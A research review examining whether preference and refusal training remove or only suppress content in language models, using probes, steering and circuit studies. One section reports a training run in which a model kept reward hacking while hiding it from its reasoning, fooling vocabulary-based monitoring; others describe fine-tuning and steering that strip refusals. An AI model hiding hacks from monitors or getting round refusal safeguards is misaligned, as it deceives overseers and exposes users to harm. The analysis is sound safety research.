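*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, a 2026 follow-up, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. They showed no bias when asked directly about transgender people, but on a word-association test in English and Spanish, they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" in most categories. So the gap between direct and indirect tests is not specific to race or to Llama, and here it can't come from the double meaning of "black". But these models are already well behind the best ones, and without their base versions we can't tell whether training narrowed or widened the gap.

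Reasoning can change a model's score on an indirect test without changing its parameters. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the tests on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning reduced some of the biases. A lower score after training is therefore poor evidence of removal, because the model may only have started to check its answers. To support a claim of removal, the score would need to stay low with reasoning switched off.

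### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also suppress written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way that developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

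During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in this vocabulary must therefore have come from the model using fewer of these words when it still mentioned a hack or when there was no hack. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

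This is unusually clear evidence that penalising a model for expressing something can fail to remove it, because Google could check the solutions directly. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, but the comparison run partly offsets these limitations.

Refusal training rewards different behaviour from the Google run, where a successful hack could still earn a high score, so training encouraged the model to keep hacking and stop talking about it. When a model learns to refuse a request for a poison recipe, raters penalise the recipe itself, and the model earns no reward for secretly retaining it. Any knowledge that survives is left over from pretraining or useful for other questions. We therefore can't use the incident to judge how much knowledge refusal training leaves behind. It is more like covert bias, where a reward model that penalises open racism but prefers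 standard English would also reward a model for hiding the racism and keeping the preference.

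## What probes can still read inside trained models

Google could detect hacks that its model did not mention, because the hacks were visible in the model's solutions. If a model has stored a recipe but never writes it, researchers can't find it in the outputs, so they examine the model's internal states, often with a probe. A successful probe shows that a state contains some information, but the model may not use it.

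### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's states distinguish tweets by Republicans from tweets by Democrats. They run labelled tweets through the model and record the state h at one layer, often at the last token. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that the formula

probability that the author is a Republican = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

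gives high values for Republicans' tweets and low values for Democrats'. Here w·h is the state's score along the direction w. Only w and b change during this training, and the language model stays as it was.

Researchers often measure a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Researchers have to calculate it on tweets that the probe did not train on, because with 600 tweets and 4,096 numbers in each state, some direction will almost always separate the training tweets perfectly, even if their labels are random. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has served as the test.

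Even when a probe succeeds on new texts, its accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey, notes that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random parameters. The probe may also learn much of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes trained to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word was assigned a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe could only get them right by memorising them.

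| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes seem equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe could have memorised most of its answers. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard check and takes a high value to mean that the state encodes the property. But a probe can avoid memorising and still read the wrong property. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests. The probes did poorly on new kinds of data, and simple methods that look only at short sequences of words performed about as well as they did. The probes turned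 out to rely on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Control tasks are also harder to design for whole texts than for single words, as Belinkov points out, and most research on preference training concerns whole texts.

### Readable information that a model does not use

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the model's internal states, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

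| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT clearly needed part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe could also easily read whether a word started a phrase, beating the 59% accuracy of always guessing the more common label, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions when it could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, the same deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, so whether a model uses some information can depend on the task.

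Newer models also show a gap between what probes can read and what affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true or a false statement. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect a model's behaviour. This improved steering considerably and lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation in medical models between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on that case.

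A probe can also fail when the information is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that reward training had led to answer falsely when dealing with a "rival". A probe trained only on conversations with an "ally" failed with rivals, but one trained on both kinds recovered the truth perfectly. Small pushes along the second probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of four strengths. This resembles disconnection, but the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of the model's internal state, and stronger ones might have worked.

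### The partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) combines probing with the other main tool, steering, to argue that preference training disconnected partisan structure from Llama 3.1's output. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at each of the 32 layers to predict the author's party. In the earliest layers, the probes did little better than guessing. From layer 14 on, the AUC stayed above 0.92, and at layer 18, which Tam chose for the later experiments, it was 0.935 in cross-validation. When asked, the model named the right party for only 64.4% of tweets, partly because many tweets, such as holiday greetings, have no political content.

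The high AUC shows that party is easy to read from the states, but not what the probe relies on. Members of Congress have their own hashtags and habits, so a probe can score higher by recognising authors unless cross-validation keeps each member's tweets in the same fold. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that it would also be useful to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words. The weak results from early layers can't replace that comparison, because in those layers the last token's state contains little information from the rest of the tweet.

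In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 prompts to both the base and the Instruct model. Some were unfinished sentences on contested topics, such as "Abortion access in America should be", while others concerned history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Each prompt's partisan score measures where the model's internal state at layer 18 falls along the probe direction, with positive numbers on the Republican side. Tam also used the sparse autoencoder to find which features each prompt activated.

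| Measure over 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The texts changed in the same way as the scores. The base model continued "The ACLU fights for" in the organisation's voice, using "we", and its score for that prompt was the lowest of all. The Instruct model described the organisation from outside and listed its causes. On the steak prompt, the two models had almost the same score and gave similar advice.

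Tam found the five policy features by ranking all features by how much they helped to predict party, then reading the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top ones. The five features included attacks on Joe Biden, progressive advocacy, and complaints about crime and inflation. To test whether such features influence the text, Tam steered both models at layer 18 along six directions, one at a time. Two were policy features, three were style features, and the sixth was the full probe direction, included for comparison. Tam tested each direction on 12 prompts at five strengths, including zero, which produced 360 texts per model.

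The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when steered with the anti-Biden feature and "a moral imperative" when steered with the progressive feature. In both cases, the Instruct model described what the programmes were designed to do, although it also mentioned systemic barriers when steered with the progressive feature. Steering did not noticeably change its advice on steak either. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure intact but stopped it from affecting the output.

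### Is the structure intact?

The probe shows that the Instruct model represents party. "Intact" also implies that the base model had the same structure before training, which a probe trained only on the Instruct model cannot show. Tam acknowledges this in a footnote and warns against interpreting the base model's scores as partisan.

The size of the scores supports that warning. In the Instruct model, Republican tweets averaged 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097. The base model's score for the Heritage Foundation prompt, 1.253, is 12 standard deviations above that average, so it probably reflects something besides party. Even the prompts that the Instruct model gave balanced answers to averaged 0.169, higher than the average Republican tweet. Tam attributes most of this offset to a constant of 0.114 that the autoencoder took from the tweets, and much of the rest to a feature for numbered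 points and cited sources. The constant doesn't fit the reported numbers well, because Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and any average of the two parties is below 0.114. Whatever the cause, these scores measure more than political leaning, so their smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean a smaller political difference.

The prompt format could also explain part of the change. *The Neutral Mask* does not say whether the Instruct model received the prompts in its chat format or which token the states came from. The Instruct model's answers often restart the sentence, as a chat reply would. The chat format adds the same closing tokens to every prompt. If Tam used it for the Instruct model and read the state at the last token, that token was the same for all 84 prompts, which could narrow the spread of scores and reduce the number of active features. Giving both models the same tokens would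 show how much of the difference comes from training.

Tam's steering experiment provides less evidence of surviving structure than it seems to. Steering moved the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as a sign that the Instruct model's representations still respond. But if d is the direction added and α its strength, the new score is

w·(h + αd) = w·h + α(w·d)

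Tam notes that the shift, α(w·d), depends only on the two directions, not on the state h. It would therefore be the same in any model with states of this size, including one trained on no text about politics. A better test would measure the effect at a later layer, where it depends on how the model processes the shift.

A direct comparison needs a probe trained on one model and tested on the other. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare how the same pair of Llama models represent truth. From short statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, they found the direction that separates a model's states for true statements from its states for false ones. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe classified the Instruct model's states about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe did, with differences of less than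 four percentage points. The base model's direction could also steer the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false".

Du and colleagues also copied states between the models while the models judged such statements. States from the base model nearly always worked in the trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. The refusal direction did not carry over as well. Removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's left them at 95%.

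These results make it plausible that partisan structure also carried over, but the facts were harmless, so developers had no reason to suppress them. The same test with partisan tweets would be much better evidence.

### Is it disconnected?

The inactive policy features may indicate partial removal. Some prompts that activated them in the base model don't in the Instruct model, so whatever linked those prompts to the features may be gone. But the features were rarely active in the base model either. The anti-Biden feature responded only to the Heritage Foundation prompt. The social justice feature responded to six prompts, three of which were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam stresses that the features were at zero in the Instruct model, not merely weaker. However, this kind of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets all others to zero, so a feature that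 has only weakened can also register as zero.

Some evidence also suggests that the features still exist. Tam identified them from tweets, and the earlier paper had recorded the Instruct model's states on those tweets. If the autoencoder used those states, the features do activate when that model reads a partisan tweet, and they would be inactive only on these prompts.

The steering results are better evidence for disconnection, because the same push changed one model's text and hardly affected the other's. But they don't show whether training cut the path or only made the model harder to push. Even at the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full probe direction, so a larger push might have worked. The six directions also didn't include a random one, which would have shown how easily any push changes each model's text.

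A stronger push did work in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam steered the Instruct model along the full probe direction on 150 prompts, changing the state by 15% to 30% of its length. Pushed to the left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system. Pushed to the right, it described the plan as "a nightmare for taxpayers" and made up a quotation from a Republican congressman. The effects were not always predictable, since both directions produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. Still, the model wrote recognisably partisan text, with politicians and think tanks from the appropriate side, so it had kept the ability to write such text, and steering could still bring it out.

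The model writes partisan text when pushed along its partisan direction, which makes removal unlikely and contradicts the claim that training severed the path from that direction to the output. Tam describes such steering as a way round the model's guardrails, but in the terms defined earlier, it is evidence of redirection with at least part of the path intact. The two policy features may be disconnected from the output at the steering strengths Tam tried.

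One result in the earlier paper suggests that the neutrality depends on how the prompt is presented. With the partisan direction deleted, the Instruct model continued the Medicare prompt by calling the plan "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". In *The Neutral Mask*, the same model, unsteered, answered the same prompt with a neutral description. Deleting the direction may have caused the difference, or the earlier experiment may have used plain text instead of the chat format. If the format was the cause, Meta's training taught the model to be neutral mainly when it replies as a chatbot.

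The type of question matters too. Other researchers have found that models lean left when they must agree or disagree with political statements. Tam argues that forced choices create this lean by ruling out balanced answers. Even if so, a consistent lean would still mean that something political affects the output. All of this evidence also comes from a single model.

### Recognising harm and refusing

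Researchers can distinguish whether a model recognises a request as harmful from whether it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the closing tokens of the chat format. They looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

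When the model accepted a harmful request, its state at the end of the instruction was similar to its state for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled its state for other accepted requests. So the model had encoded the harm, and a few tokens later its state mostly reflected whether it would refuse. A researcher who looked only at the last token could easily have concluded that the model did not represent these requests as harmful.

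The team then found a direction for harmfulness at the first position and one for refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only around 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When they added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", but with the refusal direction it generally still answered "No".

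This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement. The evidence about refusal is less clear. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may simply produce negative or refusing words, depending on the context.

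*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five families of models. While models wrote harmful answers, their internal states registered the content as harmful, even in some cases where the request had not registered as harmful. Training models to activate the two directions together made jailbreaks succeed less than a quarter as often on average. The models' recognition of harm was therefore good enough to support refusal, but ordinary training had not reliably linked the two.

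### Training a model to stop refusing

If refusal and recognition are separate, training that removes refusals might leave recognition in place. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* with three models used for writing code, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity benchmark.

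The team also trained probes, before and after the harmful training, to distinguish 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones. The probes' AUC hardly changed at any layer and stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of all three models. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the models' internal representation of harmfulness.

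Tian and colleagues note that they trained a new probe for each version of a model, so their results show that harmfulness is still readable, but the model may now represent it differently. Applying the old probe to the new states would test this. Harmful and harmless requests may also differ in vocabulary, and a probe could then separate them in almost any model that processes the words. The high AUC is therefore weak evidence that the original safety mechanism survived, but it does show that a model's behaviour can change completely without removing the information the old behaviour depended on.

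Some refusal behaviour remained after a similar experiment on one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. For 32 harmful requests, the model still assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it started to refuse and then produced harmful content. In the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, by contrast, a refusal opening almost always led to a safe answer. Harmful training can evidently leave a model likely to start a refusal but not to complete it, so a high probability of refusing at the first token doesn't guarantee that the safeguard still works.

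### Why a model that refuses should recognise harm

As with slurs, a model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, so a probe should be able to detect harmfulness even if refusal training deleted every dangerous fact. The same objection applies to Tam's probe, because a model can hardly give both sides of an argument without representing which side is which. It also applies to toxicity probes, such as the one Lee, Bai and colleagues trained for GPT-2 medium.

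Whether a probe says anything about removal depends on what it reads.

| What the probe reads | Does a well-trained model need it? | What success shows about removal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is harmful | Yes, to refuse | Almost nothing |
| Which party a text favours | Yes, to write balanced answers | Little |
| Whether a dangerous instruction is accurate | No | That knowledge survives, if the probe does better than in a never-exposed control |

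The last kind of probe would test whether a model knows the harmful content itself, such as a poison recipe. Researchers could take accurate and botched versions of the same instructions, matched in style and vocabulary, and check whether a probe can tell them apart from the model's internal states. The truth probes of Du and colleagues do this for harmless facts, and some research on unlearning uses probes to look for deleted knowledge. For refusal training, the results on harmfulness can't replace such a test, because a model could recognise every request for a poison recipe without knowing any recipe.

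The objection doesn't fully explain the results, though. After harmful training, the models that Tian and colleagues studied hardly ever refused, so they no longer had to recognise harm in order to refuse, yet probes could still read harmfulness as well as before. A likely reason is that nothing in the 300 examples rewarded the models for losing this information. Recognising what a request is about also helps a model answer it, which may be enough to preserve the information. Knowledge of chemistry could survive refusal training for a similar reason, but a probe for harmfulness cannot confirm that it does.

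## What steering and circuit studies show

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT did not use some of the information that probes could read from its internal states. A probe therefore can't show whether information that survives preference training could still produce unwanted content. To test this, researchers change something inside the model and see how the output changes.

### Why interventions are stronger evidence than probes

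Suppose a trained model never writes insults, but when researchers turn up a single number inside it, it writes fluent insults where people would. One number can't contain a vocabulary of insults, so the insults must have come from the model's own parameters. If the researchers had retrained the model on a thousand insults, those examples could have supplied them. The less information a successful intervention adds, the more clearly it shows that the model had kept the content.

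If researchers use activation patching to copy states from the base model into the trained model and the insults return, the insults may have come from the copied states rather than from anything the trained model retained. Researchers can avoid this problem by strengthening or weakening parts that the trained model already has.

Many experiments copy states from the trained model into the base model to see whether the base model becomes safer. If it does, the copied states are enough to suppress the content. But this doesn't show whether the trained model could still produce the content. Researchers can only test that by reversing the suppression in the trained model.

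Some of these studies look for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as neurons and attention heads, that together produce a behaviour.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

The claim that preference training bypasses unwanted capabilities without removing them comes largely from an experiment by Lee, Bai and colleagues. They studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each.

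They first looked for neurons that promote toxic language. They used a dataset of about 560,000 online comments to train a probe that distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose fixed patterns pointed most closely in the probe's direction, and checked which words each pattern made more likely. For one neuron, the top words included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Several others promoted swear words.

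These patterns affected the text GPT-2 produced. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, an automatic detector gave its continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a single neuron's pattern from the model's state at the last layer lowered the score to 0.305. For example, after the subtraction, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work".

Next, the team trained the model with DPO. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was what GPT-2 would normally write, and the rejected one was a toxic version made by pushing the model's states towards what the probe classed as toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

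The weights had hardly changed. Every parameter that Lee and colleagues compared, including the patterns of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version. But those neurons were now much less active. A neuron in GPT-2 multiplies the current state by its input weights and becomes active if the result is clearly positive. For example, a result of 2 gives an activity of about 1.95, and −0.5 gives about −0.15. If training shifts the state so that the result falls from 2 to −0.5, the neuron will stop promoting insults even though its own weights are the same.

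The team found such a shift, which they call an offset. It pointed in a consistent direction across prompts and came from tiny changes to the patterns of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons are inactive on any given text, which in GPT-2 means their activity is slightly below zero. Training moved most of their patterns slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying these changes by a negative activity produced a shift in the offset's direction. For example, if a neuron has an activity of −0.05 and its pattern moves by −0.001 along the offset's direction, its contribution in that direction rises by 0.00005. Across 50,000 such neurons, the total is 2.5, although no single neuron has changed noticeably. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering methods, similarly treats DPO as approximately adding one shared direction to a model's state.

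Finally, the team tried to undo the training by amplifying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (here, from Wikipedia).

| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, seven neurons amplified | 0.458 | 23.30 |

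The toxicity returned in full, but the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles did not change. Perplexity would have risen sharply if the seven neurons had added insults to everything, so they must have acted mainly in contexts where toxic language was already likely. The model had therefore kept both the toxic words and some information about when people use them. The amplification was the same for every prompt, so it could not have supplied either.

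The claim that DPO did not remove the toxicity depends mostly on the seven neurons, because the similarity of the weights is much weaker evidence. A weight vector can change by about 14% of its length and keep a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. And if small changes throughout a model can more than halve its toxicity, they could presumably also corrupt a stored fact.

That result has limitations. The amplification was large, and the main results include no comparison with seven random neurons. The team also used the same probe to generate the toxic training examples and find the toxic neurons, which may have made the effect tidier than it would be with real human preferences.

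Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the changes small and widespread. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their models without such a penalty and found more localised changes in late layers. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in their models, data and tasks.

### A few neurons or all of them

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) challenged part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. The team, which included Andrew Lee, who led the first experiment, applied DPO with the same kind of data to GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then tested how much of the fall in toxicity came from the toxic neurons.

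To do this, they set the 256 most toxic neurons in each pretrained model to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activity, this change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons set to post-DPO activity | Four larger groups set to post-DPO activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
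| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The scores come from a different detector, so the first row can't be compared with the earlier table. The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

Most of the effect came from small changes in the activity of neurons all over the model. In slightly more than half of all neurons, DPO lowered the activity if the neuron's pattern pointed towards the toxic direction and raised it if the pattern pointed away. The other neurons changed in the opposite way and made the model's state a little more toxic, but toxicity still fell overall.

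Setting all four groups of neurons to their post-DPO activity reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. The groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, so copying their changes and leaving out the rest was almost certain to lower toxicity. The experiment confirms that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't show that all these neurons are necessary.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that a much smaller share of neurons could be enough. They ranked neurons in three 7-billion-parameter models by how much DPO had changed their activity. Copying the activity of the top 20,000, about 3% to 6% of each model's neurons, into a version without DPO reproduced more than 90% of DPO's effect on safety. The same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues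 measured the safety of answers to harmful requests, whereas Yang and colleagues measured toxicity. Choosing neurons by how much they changed also finds the important ones more efficiently than choosing them by how toxic their patterns are.

So the idea that DPO works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons does not hold up, at least in the larger models. This is consistent with the earlier result in GPT-2, where amplifying seven neurons brought back the toxicity. That result shows that the model could still produce toxic text, even if DPO had suppressed it mainly through other neurons.

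Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' patterns before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four models, and they conclude that training only "thinly masked" harmful capabilities. This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which made the pretrained models less toxic but did not restore toxicity in the trained ones. The evidence that toxicity survived in Llama, Gemma and Mistral is therefore less direct than for GPT-2.

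Two other results show that suppression alone can achieve what DPO does. Yang and colleagues left the weights of four pretrained models unchanged and adjusted the activity of 55% of neurons by 1% each while the models ran. Toxicity fell at least as far as it had after DPO in all four, although text quality scores also fell somewhat. Chen and colleagues ran DPO but trained only a factor that multiplies each neuron's activity. These models became much safer, yet removing the factors would restore the earlier models exactly. Both are clear cases of redirection, but neither shows what happens when training can change every parameter.

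### A model that knows the right answer

Some of the clearest evidence about factual knowledge, as opposed to toxicity, comes from Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

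Guessing would get about 50% right, so the model's answers alone suggested that it had never known the facts. The researchers considered three explanations. The harmful context might have changed which answer the model represented as correct. The model might have selected the right answer and then switched to the wrong one in a late layer. Or something might have stopped it from ever selecting the right answer.

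They tested the first explanation with a learned feature that is normally active on correct answers. With the harmful statement, the feature was less active overall but still favoured the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented the right answer.

The researchers tested the other two explanations by looking at attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies more information from the tokens that match best. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku normally match a query for the answer to a multiple-choice question with the key of the correct option, and copy that option's letter forward. With the harmful statement, these heads often attended more to the wrong option, which ruled out a late switch.

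The interference came from a feature the team call "refuse and redirect", which is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In these heads, it reduced attention to words the model had represented as harmful. It had almost no direct interaction with the feature for correct answers. The correct option lost its usual advantage because of how the model responded to harm, and the heads often passed on the wrong letter.

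Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%. The intervention was the same for every question and contained no information about which option was right. The chance of getting about 120 of 129 two-option questions right by guessing is less than one in 10^25, so the answers must have come from the model. Suppressing the feature's effect on only some attention heads in the middle layers gave the same result.

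This is redirection with the path to the output intact, as defined earlier, because suppressing one feature was enough to restore the output. Separate probes would have detected the correct answer and harm, but not how the two interacted.

The mechanism isn't fully clear. Making the correct option seem less harmful didn't consistently raise accuracy, as it should have if attention fell because that option seemed harmful. Making the wrong option seem more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. The team suggest that many layers contribute to the assessment of harm, which would make it hard to suppress at any one point. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

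The base model still answered every question correctly after the harmful statement, so post-training must have caused the effect. Goel and colleagues leave open whether post-training built the mechanism or applied an existing one to new situations.

However, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the same questions perfectly without the harmful statement, so it was clear without an intervention that the model had kept these facts. Training had never penalised the answers in every context, as it might penalise a recipe for a poison. The study shows that a model can withhold facts it has kept and score as if it lacked them. It doesn't show whether a model also keeps knowledge that it never displays.

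### Different training, different refusals

Refusal often depends on a low-dimensional signal inside the model, as Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) confirms this for safety refusals, although refusals in other contexts turned out to be more complex. Other researchers in 2026 studied where this signal comes from and whether it depends on the training method.

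Part of the refusal mechanism seems to exist before any refusal training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeEvo* that base models already refuse some harmful requests, from 16% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Llama-3-8B on one dataset. They searched each base model for a small circuit that could produce refusals without the model's other neurons. The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the components searched and refused every harmful request in that dataset. Switching off these circuits in the full base models raised the rate of harmful answers on another benchmark from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random components had a much smaller effect.

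If a base model can already both refuse and comply, refusal training can work by making refusal more likely, without deleting anything. This fits the results from output probabilities, where training mostly changed how answers begin.

But the search may have created some of what it found. In Llama-3-8B, it made about a million yes-or-no choices about which components to keep, guided by training on refusals. That many choices could probably assemble a circuit for behaviour that the model never organised as one. Comparing the circuit with random components doesn't rule this out, because nobody optimised the random ones. Two independent searches at the same stage of training found circuits that shared only 26% of their components on average. Either the model can refuse in many overlapping ways, or the search can build a refusal circuit from many different parts.

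Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied some of the weights, rather than the activity, of safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They then tested requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, copying the weights of all the neurons transferred 27 of 30 refusals on a standard benchmark, while copying the attention weights transferred 10. They also copied the neuron weights in blocks of four layers, starting with the most effective block, which was layers 8 to 11 in all six searches. Adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks interact.

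The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways. Plain fine-tuning used example answers, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO used pairs of better and worse answers. The data was similar for all three, though ORPO used fewer prompts.

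For each trained model, the team found the direction that separated its states for harmful and harmless prompts. In all three families, the directions after plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced a signal that peaked in the later-middle layers and then declined, while after reasoning-augmented training the signal rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

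The most important components also changed with the training method. In Llama, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning came from one attention head near the end of the network, which worked against refusal. After reasoning-augmented training, it came from the neurons in the last layer, which strongly supported refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over the neurons of several layers. These results differed between model families, and for some models, resampling the prompts changed the ranking of components.

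The methods also differed in how well they worked. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with Llama fell from 65.5% in the base model to 34.3% after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after reasoning-augmented training, and 1.2% after ORPO. These figures don't measure how much harmful knowledge each model kept, and the ORPO model may know as much as the one that received plain fine-tuning.

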